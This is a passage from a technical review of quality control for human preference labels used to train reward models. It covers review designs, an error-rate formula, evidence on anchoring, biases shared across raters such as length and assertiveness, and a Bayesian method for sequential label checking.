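It is less clear whether the estimated labels help by correcting wrong labels or by removing close calls, more of which the method classifies as ties. On MultiPref, the method left about 7,400 training pairs instead of 9,200, a reduction of 19%, and training time per epoch fell by the same percentage. Huang and colleagues attribute the shorter training time to reduced noise and a more efficient focus on good labels, but the smaller number of pairs is enough to explain it. A comparison that dropped the same number of contested pairs without estimating raters' reliability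 would help to separate the effect of correcting labels from that of removing close calls.

The HelpSteer2 results are also uncertain because the dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one person, so "rater 5" may be many different people. If the extra ratings that HelpSteer2 collected for disputed pairs occupy the later positions, low reliability scores for those positions may partly reflect harder pairs rather than worse raters.

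## One rater reviewing another: errors caught, errors added and anchoring

Weighting raters by reliability can't reveal an error that all of them made, but another person checking the label might notice it. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they usually start from someone else's answer, so a review can add errors as well as remove them. Klie and colleagues list such checks among the good practices for making a dataset, but note that few studies have measured how they affect quality.

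### Three ways to check a label

In a pass-or-fail review, the reviewer sees the existing label and accepts or rejects it. If the label only records which of two responses is better, a rejection implies that the reviewer prefers the other one or thinks they are equal. On the six-point scale that Ines used, a reviewer who rejected −2 could have wanted −1, −3 or 3, so somebody still has to decide what to do with the pair.

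A reviewer who finds a poor label can send it back to the person who made it. Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, call this "Redo Until Accepted". One person labels each image, and an expert returns the work until it is good enough. From their experience with a large project, they expect this to be slower at first than combining several people's labels by a fixed rule, even though only one person labels each image. But the annotators learn from the feedback, and some become good enough to review others. Combining independent labels is easier to organise and shows how far people agree, but it doesn't show annotators what they did wrong. They also describe a mixed design, in which several people label each image, an expert reviews each person's work separately, and staff combine the accepted versions.

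In a correction review, the reviewer replaces labels that seem wrong. If the developer keeps both versions, staff can see how often each reviewer changes labels and in which direction. Unchanged labels are harder to interpret because the record is the same whether the reviewer read both responses and agreed or clicked "approve" after a glance. Reviewers can be tempted to approve at a glance when they are paid per label.

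In a blind second rating, another person rates the pair without seeing the existing label, and staff compare the two afterwards. This gives a fair measure of agreement, which approving an existing label doesn't. If the pair has a right answer, a mismatch shows that at least one rater is wrong but not which one, so the developer has to get a third judgment or drop the pair.

### When a review lowers the error rate

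Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 labels, each of which says A or B, and 200 of them are wrong. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong before the review, c the share of wrong labels that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right labels that the reviewer spoils. Wrong labels that survive the review make up e(1 − c) of the total, and newly spoiled ones make up (1 − e)f:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

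Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong (e = 0.20), and a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong labels (c = 0.6) but spoils 5% of the right ones (f = 0.05). The reviewer corrects 120 labels and spoils 40, which leaves 80 + 40 = 120 wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 12%. A second reviewer with the same c and f would reduce it to 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.092, or 9.2%, and a third would reduce it to 8.2%.

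The error rate stops falling when reviewers spoil as many labels as they correct. If e is the error rate, c the share of wrong labels a reviewer corrects and f the share of right labels a reviewer spoils, this happens when ec = (1 − e)f, or e = f / (c + f). With c = 0.60 and f = 0.05, that is about 7.7%. Each review closes 65% of the remaining gap to that level, so most of the benefit comes from the first one.

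A review lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the share of labels that are wrong, c is the share of wrong labels the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right labels the reviewer makes wrong. This means more than half of the reviewer's changes must be corrections. When 20% of the labels are wrong, there are four right labels for every wrong one, so c must be more than four times f. With c = 0.2 and f = 0.05, a reviewer who checks 1,000 labels corrects 40 and spoils 40, so the error rate stays at 20%.

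| Error rate before review | After review, c = 0.6, f = 0.05 | After review, c = 0.2, f = 0.05 | After review, c = 0.6, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.5% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 3.0% |

A dataset is harder to improve when few of its labels are wrong. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 23.9% of the labels are wrong in TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, places and organisations, but only 6.1% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a dataset for finding names in text. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong labels (c = 0.6) but introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones (f = 0.05) would cut the error rate in TACRED to 13.4% and raise it in CoNLL-2003 to 7.1%.

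Counting a reviewer's changes doesn't show whether they help. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong labels (c = 0.6) and wrongly changes 5% of the correct ones (f = 0.05) makes 160 changes. A reviewer with c = 0.2 and f = 0.15 would also make 160 changes, but 120 of them would be mistakes, and the error rate would rise from 20% to 28%.

The error rate also depends on whether staff reverse or discard rejected labels. Discarding them in the original example leaves 840 labels, of which 80 are wrong, or 9.5%. Discarding lowers the error rate whenever the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones, which is a much easier condition to meet than the one for reversing. Even the reviewer with c = 0.2 and f = 0.05, whose corrections left the error rate unchanged, would bring it down to 17.4%. However, discarding removes 16% of the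 data in the original example, and the discarded pairs may well include many of the difficult ones.

Suppose instead that two people rate each pair blind, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of the pairs, and 5.9% of the agreed labels are wrong. If a third such rater decides the other 32%, the overall error rate is 10.4%, with an average of 2.32 ratings per pair. The correction review, in which the second rater fixes 60% of the errors (c = 0.6) and wrongly changes 5% of the correct labels (f = 0.05), has an error rate of 12% with two judgments per pair. Neither design is clearly better on these numbers, and small changes in c, f or the independence of the errors would change which one has the lower error rate.

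The formula also assumes that each reviewer catches the same share of the remaining errors. Real reviewers probably catch the easy ones first. Suppose 50 of the 200 wrong labels would get past every reviewer, because the reviewers all share the original rater's mistaken belief, while each reviewer corrects 80% of the other errors. The first review still corrects 120 labels and lowers the error rate to 12%. But the second review lowers it only to 10.8%, and with further reviews it levels off near 10.6% instead of 7.7%.

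### Workers who build on earlier answers

Estimates of c and f for preference labels are hard to find, but researchers have studied other tasks in which people either work alone or start from someone else's work. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, ran three such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared an iterative version, in which each worker saw earlier workers' answers, with a parallel version, in which the same number of people worked alone.

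In one experiment, six workers wrote factual descriptions of each of 30 images. Workers in the iterative version could edit the best description so far, and five others voted on whether to replace it with the new text. Other workers then rated the final descriptions from 1 to 10. The iterative descriptions scored 7.9, compared with 7.4 for the non-iterative ones, a small but statistically significant difference. They were also longer, at about 336 characters compared with 241, and the difference in ratings disappeared once Little and colleagues allowed for length. Longer descriptions can hold more facts, so the raters may have been right to prefer them, but the result is evidence that later workers added material, not that they corrected mistakes. The votes also protected against bad edits, whereas many review pipelines accept a reviewer's change without a vote.

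In another experiment, workers suggested names for six invented companies. Names from the iterative version scored slightly higher on average (6.4 versus 6.2), but for four of the six companies the best name came from someone working alone. Seeing earlier names led workers to suggest more similar ones. For an online chat company, the first worker in the chain used the word "chat" in all five suggestions, and the next two workers used it in all ten of theirs. Only 3 of the 15 corresponding names from people working alone contained it.

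The transcription experiment is closest to labelling, because each word has a right answer. Sixteen workers tried to read each of 12 blurred passages, and those in the iterative version saw the latest guess for every word. Taking the most common guess for each word, the iterative version got 65% of the words right and the parallel version 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the iterative version did badly on some passages. One passage warned visitors not to touch anything in a house full of old and expensive things. Early workers in the chain misread it as an offer of help, later workers kept most of their guesses, and after 16 people the transcription was only 30% correct. Several people working alone read the same passage almost perfectly.

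Little (2011), in *Programming with Human Computation*, suggests that the wrong guesses were hard to change because they made a kind of sense together. A preference label with a plausible written reason could have the same effect on a reviewer. The 2010 paper reported that workers who saw earlier guesses finished faster, but Little's later analysis, which allowed for the skewed distribution of working times, found no significant difference.

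Little and colleagues also point out that anyone who leaves a guess unchanged is in effect voting for it, so a word that one person guessed and fifteen accepted may seem to have the support of sixteen people. When they instead measured how often at least one worker guessed the right word, the parallel version did slightly better, at 76% compared with 71%, although this difference could also be due to chance.

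Starting from someone else's answer can also work well. Mayer and Heck (2022), in *Sequential collaboration*, had groups of four to six people answer general knowledge questions or locate cities on maps, each starting from the previous person's answer. The final answers were about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent ones. Mayer and Heck (2024), in *Modeling dependent group judgments*, add that changes become rarer and smaller along the chain while accuracy rises. People can leave an answer alone if they know nothing better, which probably keeps f low. But a numerical estimate can improve a little at each step, whereas a reviewer who disagrees with "A better" must keep or reverse it, unless the scale records how much better A is.

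### Anchoring among trained annotators

Anchoring is easier to see when different people review different drafts of the same material. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) used this design to study grammatical annotation in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. For each word, an annotator gives its part of speech, the word it depends on, and the type of relation between the two. A program called a parser can draft these annotations, and many language datasets consist of parser drafts that people have corrected.

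The five annotators were students of linguistics, or of engineering with linguistics as a second subject. They had completed two months of training and five months of similar work, so they were far more practised than most crowdworkers. For each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, Berzak and colleagues assigned them to five roles at random:

1. One person annotated the sentence from scratch.
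2. Another reviewed that annotation.
3. Another reviewed a draft from a parser called Turbo.
4. Another reviewed a draft from a parser called RBG.
5. The remaining person judged the places where the three reviewed versions differed.

The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had written the draft. They also had to delete a marker beside each word to approve it, so they could not approve a word by leaving it unchanged.

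Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against each of the three reviewed versions. The table shows the share of words where a parser's draft matched the reviewed version on both the dependency and its type.

| Version used as the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's draft, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's draft, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

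The two parsers scored almost equally against the human version of the answer key. Each scored about 6 or 7 points higher when the key was a corrected copy of its own draft. Each also gained 2 or 3 points when the key was corrected from the other parser's draft, because the two parsers share some tendencies that human annotators lack. A researcher who used only the key based on Turbo's draft would wrongly conclude that Turbo was the better parser.

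Where the human version differed from the one based on Turbo's draft, judges preferred the human version in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the kind of annotation. For RBG's draft the range was 57% to 61%, and the lowest figure was not statistically significant. These preferences count against one possible explanation for the higher scores, that the drafts helped reviewers find right answers that people working from scratch had missed.

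Most of the damage came from mistakes peculiar to one parser. When a reviewer had approved an answer that appeared in neither the other parser's output nor the human version, judges preferred the human answer 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers agreed on an answer that differed from the human one, the judges were much more evenly divided. Careful, trained reviewers had approved one parser's mistakes, although their colleagues usually recognised the better answer when they saw the options side by side.

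Reviewers may also anchor on human drafts. Those who reviewed human annotations left both the dependency and its type unchanged for 94.8% of words. In a separate experiment on 300 newspaper sentences, two people who annotated from scratch agreed on only 88.3%. Anchoring would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap doesn't measure anchoring, because the texts were different and a good draft also helps a reviewer avoid slips.

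The newspaper experiment also shows that review can help. Two other people each reviewed one of the two annotations without seeing the other, and agreement between the two versions rose from 88.3% to 90.3%. The reviewers had no shared draft to anchor them to the same answers, so they probably removed some real errors. Agreement between two people who review the same draft is much less informative, because both may have kept the same mistake.

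### How far this applies to preference labels

No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions of raters who saw an earlier human preference label with those of raters who did not. Estimates of how strong anchoring is in preference data therefore have to come from related tasks, and there are reasons to think the effect could be either stronger or weaker than in those tasks.

Grammar annotation has detailed rules, so a reviewer can often prove that a draft is wrong. A reviewer who feels that a response is slightly less helpful than its label suggests has less evidence and may defer to the label more readily. But a grammar reviewer has to check dozens of small decisions in a sentence, while a preference label is one decision that is hard to overlook. A parser can also make errors that no person would make, which may make them easier for a reviewer to notice. A human rater's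 mistake, such as preferring the longer answer, is one the reviewer might have made too.

Raters do seem to be vulnerable to anchoring on tasks that call for interpretation. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccine decisions with themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. When the workers saw no suggestions, their combined tags included 40% of those that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, their combined tags included 81% to 87% of them. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident about the task.

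Five of these workers labelled each excerpt independently, but the majority label still moved towards the suggestions, because a vote can't remove an anchor that all the voters have seen. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes the same problem in research on public ratings, where people tend to follow the early opinions they see, so their errors become correlated. Schroeder and colleagues had no answer key beyond the crowd's own majority, so their experiment shows that the labels changed but not that they got worse.

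Following a suggestion helps when the suggestion is right. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had university students sort tweets by their attitude to government measures. On control tweets that experts had already labelled, students were right 71% of the time without suggestions and 91% of the time with suggestions from a model trained on expert labels. Across the study, students rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions they saw.

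But about 97% of the suggestions on the control tweets were right, so those students would have done even better by accepting all of them. The error-rate formula predicts that review does harm in a case like this, where the reviewers were less accurate than the labels they were checking. They must have changed at least 6% of the correct labels to wrong ones. The model's accuracy on the control tweets was inflated because Beck and colleagues drew them from the same 200 tweets they had used to build it. On tweets held back from training, it was right only 68% of the time.

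In the formula, anchoring lowers both c and f, because a reviewer who defers to the existing label corrects fewer wrong labels and also changes fewer right labels to wrong ones. Suppose anchoring halves both, from c = 0.6 and f = 0.05 to c = 0.3 and f = 0.025. If 20% of the first labels are wrong, the review reduces the error rate to 16% instead of 12%. If only 5% are wrong, the review raises the error rate to 5.9% instead of 6.8%. Anchoring is therefore harmful mainly when the first labels are poor, which is also when a developer has most reason to pay for a review.

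The experiment in *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of one person reviewing another. At Google, professional translators marked the errors in machine translations, then edited a set of marks that came from themselves, a colleague or a program, without knowing which. They left 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged, 62% to 67% of a colleague's, and about 48% of a program's, so they clearly did not defer to everything they saw. They also added many new marks, and when reviewing a colleague's work they added more than half as many as were already there.

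Riley and colleagues tested whether reviewers trusted existing marks too much by adding false ones. They marked short stretches of text as major errors where none of three translators had found an error. Reviewers left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in English–German ones. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who left 78.8% unchanged. An average value of c can therefore hide a reviewer who accepts most false marks.

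Overall, the review seems to have helped. Two translators working separately on English–German ranked a pair of translations the same way about 57% of the time. After one had reviewed their own marks and the other had reviewed a third translator's, the figure was about 65%. No translator had contributed to both sides, so the rise did not come from copying. Agreement does not prove accuracy, and the main benefit was that reviewers found errors the first translator had missed. A preference label is a single choice, so there is less for a reviewer to find, though they may still spot a fact that the first rater overlooked.

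*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment with preference labels on a related effect called choice blindness. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page that asked for an explanation presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 cases, and some praised the response they had just rejected. One participant had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

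This study did not test review, and it probably overstates how much a reviewer would miss. The participants believed they had made the choice themselves, could no longer see the other response, and were told to explain the choice, not to check it. The study still suggests that asking someone to justify a label is a poor way to find mistakes in it, and that reviewers should see both responses.

Together, the experiments make it likely that seeing an earlier label biases reviewers towards it in preference data too, and that skill and training reduce this bias without removing it. They don't supply values of c and f for preference projects, so a developer has to measure those on its own data.

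### Reducing anchoring, and what it costs

Hiding the first label removes the anchor and turns the review into a blind second rating. The main drawback is that the two ratings will often differ. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often contradicted their own earlier choices when they could not see them, so two different people will disagree frequently even if both are careful. In the example with raters who are right 80% of the time, 32% of pairs need a third judgment, while the reviewer with c = 0.6 and f = 0.05 changes only 16% of the labels. Blind rating also fails to catch mistakes that both raters make.

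A blind reviewer also doesn't see the earlier raters' reasons, such as Ruth's note about the boiling point. One compromise is for reviewers to record their own choice, then see the earlier label and reasons and revise their choice if they want to. The developer gets an independent rating and reviewers can still use the note, but the developer has to pay them to read every pair in full and to look at some pairs twice.

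A cheaper test for anchoring is to hide the first label from reviewers on a random sample of pairs. If they disagree with that label on 16% of the pairs where they can see it and 32% of the pairs where they can't, seeing it clearly influences them. Pairs with known answers are needed to tell whether that influence helps or hurts accuracy. With 100 hidden labels, the 32% would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a sample of that size could detect a 16-point gap but not a small one.

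Berzak and colleagues propose a different way to save effort in grammatical annotation, in which people review drafts where several parsers agree and annotate everything else from scratch. A preference project could do something similar by showing reviewers the label only where independent raters had agreed. This would reserve blind ratings for contested pairs, but reviewers might approve errors that the first raters had in common.

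Assigning reviewers at random makes the effects of anchoring easier to see and keeps them from concentrating in one part of the data, though it doesn't weaken the anchor itself. If the same lenient reviewer always checks Omar's labels, Omar's preference for practical tips goes uncorrected in all of them. With random assignment, each reviewer gets a comparable mixture of work, so one who approves far more than the others stands out. The translators changed few of their own marks, so staff should not assign people to review their own labels.

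Random assignment needs several reviewers who can handle any pair in the batch, and they are hard to find if the prompts cover medicine, law and six languages. Staff can randomize within each subject instead, but there is little to randomize if only two people are qualified in a subject. Random assignment also breaks up lasting pairs of rater and reviewer, which loses some of the learning from feedback that Ahmadzadeh and colleagues value.

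Staff can measure c directly by planting known errors. They take pairs with well-established answers, reverse some of the labels, and mix all the pairs into the reviewer's queue. The pairs left with correct labels are needed to measure f. Without them, staff couldn't distinguish a reviewer who catches every planted error from one who rejects every label.

These checks take paid work that yields no new labels. In the study by Beck and colleagues, 30 of every 100 tweets were control items. Precise estimates also require many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100, the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 50% to 70%. Achieving the same precision for each of 20 reviewers takes 2,000 planted errors, plus the correct labels needed to estimate f. Pooling the results would require fewer, but the average would have hidden the translator who left 78.8% of the false marks in place.

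Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. Riley and colleagues deliberately made theirs severe so that they could be confident the marks were wrong. Reversing the label on a pair where one response is plainly better will likewise give too favorable a value of c, because real errors tend to occur in pairs like the pasta one, where the wrong answer looks good. The most realistic test items are past mistakes that an expert has since corrected, but these are scarce, and each one takes an expert's time. Staff also have to record every label they reverse and restore it before training, or the planted errors will end up in the training data.

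## Biases that raters at every stage share

Even raters who never see one another's labels can make the same mistake. If the reviewer and the adjudicator had shared Ines's preference for length, the pasta pair would have gone through every stage with the wrong label.

### Where shared bias comes from

People at different stages of a project often work from the same guidelines. If these ask for "thorough" answers and don't mention padding, first raters, reviewers and adjudicators may all come to favour longer answers. Training can add to shared biases, since feedback teaches raters to judge as the project staff do. An interface that hides the end of a long response behind a "show more" button also hides any errors there from raters at every stage. People from one rater pool also tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and raters who use the same AI tool would share its errors.

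Raters can also share a reaction to surface features of a response, such as its length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much length sways practising lawyers. They had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and the better answer in a pair was almost always the longer one. For a follow-up, they kept each top-quality answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, so that the weaker answer was now longer by about the same amount as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the top-quality answer in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original pairs.

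If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would choose the top-quality answer 57% of the time at equal length, halfway between the two figures. Length would then explain about two-thirds of that answer's original lead over chance, though this estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 43% to 94%. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that a longer legal answer may also contain more useful analysis, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. Still, the lawyers in the main study had a median of ten years' experience, so expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect of length.

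Ordinary users also tended to choose longer responses. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had taken part in PRISM and showed them four models' responses to each opening prompt. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a response being chosen. If the four responses were otherwise equally attractive, one that was 100 characters longer than the rest would be chosen about 34% of the time instead of 25%.

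Raters' preference for longer responses varies in strength. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models used as judges, human raters preferred the longer response most often in Hindi, choosing it in 85.6% of relevance comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in its human preference data as consistent but modest, with chosen responses only slightly longer on average than rejected ones.

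Confident wording can mislead raters too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of responses and found that raters preferred more assertive ones. Assertiveness also affected how they marked errors, and a recent review of this work in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) says that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Kirk and colleagues found less of an effect in conversations about values, controversies and wellbeing. Models that took clear positions got no higher ratings after accounting for length and other traits. But taking a clear position on a controversy differs from sounding sure about a fact such as a boiling point, which seems more likely to hide a factual error.

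Participants in *PRISM-X* also gave higher ratings to models that flattered them and avoided disagreement. After adjusting for length, each extra point on a ten-point scale of this behaviour was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100. A second rater may find this bias easier to resist than length bias, because someone judging another person's conversation isn't the one being flattered.

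A response's position on the screen can also sway raters. Kirk and colleagues placed the models' responses in random positions, and found that position biases were much stronger in users simulated by a language model than in the human participants. Staff can show response A first to half the raters and response B first to the other half, so that the bias largely averages out. They can't swap the lengths of two responses this way. The original PRISM study dealt with length by telling models to keep their answers under 50 words, but a developer who wants a model to write long reports can't do that.

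Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever one is asked, as another bias that could affect raters. It would matter most in pass-or-fail reviews, where agreeing means approving the label.

### A model that tracks both the label and the bias

Successive approvals are weaker evidence that a label is right if a shared bias could have produced them. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking labels one step at a time, jointly estimates whether the current label is right and whether a shared bias is active. At each step, an algorithm compares several actions and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of ending up with a wrong label.

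| Action | What happens | Cost in the main simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Another judge passes or fails the current label, which stays the same | 1 |
| Relabel | Another judge gives a new label, which replaces the current one if they differ | 3 |
| Arbitrate | A more reliable judge gives a final label, and checking ends | 8 |
| Accept | Checking ends with the current label | 0 |

The algorithm can also leave a pair unlabeled, for a penalty of 10, while a wrong final label carries a penalty of 20. In a second version, where mistakes matter more, these penalties rise to 20 and 80.

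Inspecting resembles a pass-or-fail review, and relabelling resembles a blind second rating. Arbitration resembles adjudication, except that a pair can go to arbitration even when all the raters agreed, if a shared bias might explain their agreement.

The chance that a label passes inspection depends on two numbers. The signal measures how well judges can tell right labels from wrong ones, and the shift measures how far an active bias pushes them towards the current label:

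chance of a pass = σ(signal + shift) if the label is right

chance of a pass = σ(−signal + shift) if the label is wrong

Here σ is the function from the reward-model formula. The shift is zero when no bias is active. Suppose the signal is 1 and an active bias adds a shift of 2. Suppose also that the label has a 50% chance of being right and that, separately, there is a 30% chance of an active bias in its favour. There are then four possibilities:

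| Label | Bias | Sum inside σ | Chance of a pass | Probability before any inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Inactive | 1 | 73% | 35% |
| Right | Active | 3 | 95% | 15% |
| Wrong | Inactive | −1 | 27% | 35% |
| Wrong | Active | 1 | 73% | 15% |

A wrong label that the bias favours passes 73% of the time, as often as a correct label does without bias, so the two cases remain indistinguishable however many inspections are added.

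Someone who ignores the shared bias will treat each pass as independent evidence. A right label is 2.72 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (73.1% against 26.9%), so three passes multiply the odds that the label is right by about 20 and raise confidence from 50% to 95%. The correct calculation multiplies each starting probability in the table by the chance of three passes, which gives about an 80% chance that the label is right.

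More inspections don't push that figure towards certainty. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, it will fail about 27% of inspections. Those failures make it unlikely that the label is right and favoured by bias, because such labels pass 95% of the time. The many passes make it unlikely that the label is wrong with no bias. The two remaining possibilities, that the label is right with no bias or wrong with bias, started at 35% and 15%. No inspection changes their ratio, so confidence that the label is right settles at 35 / (35 + 15) = 70%. It is at 70% after 8 passes and 3 failures, while the calculation that ignores bias gives 99.3%.

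Confidence also settles at 70% if the label is right and no bias is active, because the record of passes and failures looks the same. If the starting probabilities are accurate, 70% of the labels with such a record would be right. Confidence settles at about 90% if the label starts with an 80% chance of being right instead of 50%. It also settles at 90% if the label starts at 50% but the chance of bias is 10% instead of 30%. A developer can't learn the chance of bias from passes and failures that fit both explanations, so it needs some pairs whose answers it knows from another source.

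The two cases match exactly only when the shift is twice the signal, but a near match is almost as bad. With a shift of 2.2, it would take about 800 inspections, on average, to make one explanation 20 times more likely relative to the other. Yang, Liwang and colleagues found a near match in LLMBar, a set of response pairs with known human preferences. On its deliberately misleading pairs, further judgments from language models supported right initial choices 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5%.

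Smaller biases do less damage. If a bias shifts raters' judgments by less than the signal, wrong labels still fail more than half their inspections, so with enough inspections even a calculation that ignores bias will reject them. When the shift is larger than the signal, each further inspection tends to raise the probability that this calculation assigns to a wrong label the bias favours.

### When a new label helps

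Asking for a new label can separate right, unbiased labels from wrong labels favoured by bias if the bias has less influence on relabelling. In one of the paper's examples, relabelling has a signal of 1.2 and a shift of only 0.8. A new label then agrees with the right labels 77% of the time and with the wrong ones 40% of the time.

Suppose confidence in the current label is 70% after inspections. If the new label agrees with it, confidence rises to 82%. If they differ, the new label replaces the current one and has a 53% chance of being right. Overall, this step raises the chance that the kept label is right from 70% to about 72%. It may help more by showing which pairs need arbitration, because the uncertainty is now concentrated in the pairs where the labels differ.

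Relabelling doesn't help if the bias is as strong relative to the signal as it was for inspection. With a signal of 1.2 and a shift of 2.4, the new label agrees 77% of the time in both cases. This could happen if a second rater from Ines's pool labelled the pasta pair without seeing her label. The rater would still see the same long answer and might well take its length as a sign of care. Giving the rater a table of boiling points would help more, because it would strengthen the signal without changing the rater's preference for long answers.

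Judges can also be good at spotting wrong labels but not at replacing them. On LLMJudge, a set of relevance ratings, Yang, Liwang and colleagues found that further judgments supported correct initial labels about 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Yet the replacement labels contained more errors than the initial labels.

Whether to accept a label that is 70% likely to be right depends on how much harm a wrong label does. If a wrong label means a loss of 20, accepting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6. An arbitrator with a signal of 1.8 and no bias is right 86% of the time, so arbitration has an expected loss of 8 + 0.14 × 20, or nearly 11, where the 8 is for the arbitration itself. Accepting is therefore better. If a wrong label means a loss of 80, arbitration is better, with an expected loss of about 19 compared with 24 for accepting.

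The algorithm also needs information about how the label's correctness is related to the bias. Suppose the label has a 50% chance of being right and the bias has a 50% chance of being active. If the bias is active mainly when the label is wrong, inspections give the judge very little information, and in the paper's example the best first step is to relabel. If the bias is active mainly when the label is right, right labels pass inspection 95% of the time and wrong ones 27%, so the best first step is to inspect. A method that keeps only the two 50% figures can't distinguish between these situations.

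### Results in simulations and with language models

Yang, Liwang and colleagues compared *JABER* with a version that tracks the two unknowns separately and another that ignores bias. The table shows their results for two possible biases and a label that starts with a 50% chance of being right.

| | *JABER* | Unknowns tracked separately | Bias ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, if a wrong label costs 20 | 7.95 | 8.29 | 8.22 |
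| Wrong labels accepted, if each costs 20 | 26.4% | 21.5% | 22.1% |
| Expected cost, if a wrong label costs 80 | 18.37 | 19.86 | 19.91 |
| Wrong labels accepted, if each costs 80 | 4.5% | 12.9% | 15.2% |

*JABER* saved money by accepting more wrong labels when mistakes were cheap, and accepted far fewer when they were expensive. Across 25 combinations of bias strengths with expensive mistakes, *JABER* cost an average of 4.65% less than tracking the unknowns separately, with savings ranging from 0.6% to 13.2%. In another experiment with expensive mistakes, planning several steps ahead cost 10% less than planning one step at a time.

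The simulated judgments came from the same formula the algorithm uses, and the algorithm was given the true signals and shifts. The results therefore show how much the algorithm saves if raters behave as the formula describes, but not whether they do. The method can tolerate some error in its settings. When Yang, Liwang and colleagues changed the assumed bias strengths by 20% or the chances of bias by 40%, costs rose by at most 4.2%.

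They then tried the method on 40 claims from FEVER, a dataset of factual claims checked against Wikipedia. They gave 32 claims a correct initial label and 8 a wrong one. To create a shared bias, they gave the language models that inspected and relabelled a potentially misleading background text for each claim. The model that arbitrated looked up its own evidence without seeing the text. None of these models saw the current label or any earlier judgments, so they could still make the same errors, but not by anchoring on one another's judgments.

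One claim said that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book was published that day, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct, but the background text gave the date as 22 September. An inspection and a new label both supported the claim, and the new label replaced the old one. The algorithm estimated a 76% chance that the new label was right but still sent the claim to arbitration, where the arbitrator restored the correct label.

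*JABER* and the version that tracked the unknowns separately both made no errors on the 40 claims, but *JABER* cost 2.7% less because it used 36 inspections instead of 58. The version that ignored bias made one error, too few to show a reliable difference. The best fixed sequence of steps, chosen with *JABER*'s own model, gave the same labels at the same cost, so adapting the order of checks to each claim brought no benefit here. With lower penalties for mistakes and unresolved claims, *JABER* cost 19% more than the version that tracked the unknowns separately.

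All the judges in the FEVER test were language models, so it does not measure human review. The test shows that the method can work when its designers know where the bias comes from and have an arbitrator without that bias. A team collecting preference data may have neither, and would have to estimate the signals and shifts for its own raters.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

One way to look for shared bias is to have two pools of people rate the same pairs. Jha did this with MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs.

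The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so about half of them had no expert majority to compare with the crowd's. The results therefore depend heavily on how the analysis treats split votes. If every split counts as a tie, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners on 2.5% of the pairs, compared with 29.8% under another tie-breaking rule.

Jha avoided the problem by keeping only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, or about 265 pairs. On another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

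Raters are more likely to agree when one response is clearly better, so this selection favours easier pairs, and Jha therefore treats 9.2% as a minimum. The 2.5% figure is consistent with this because it is the same 265 or so pairs as a share of the whole dataset.

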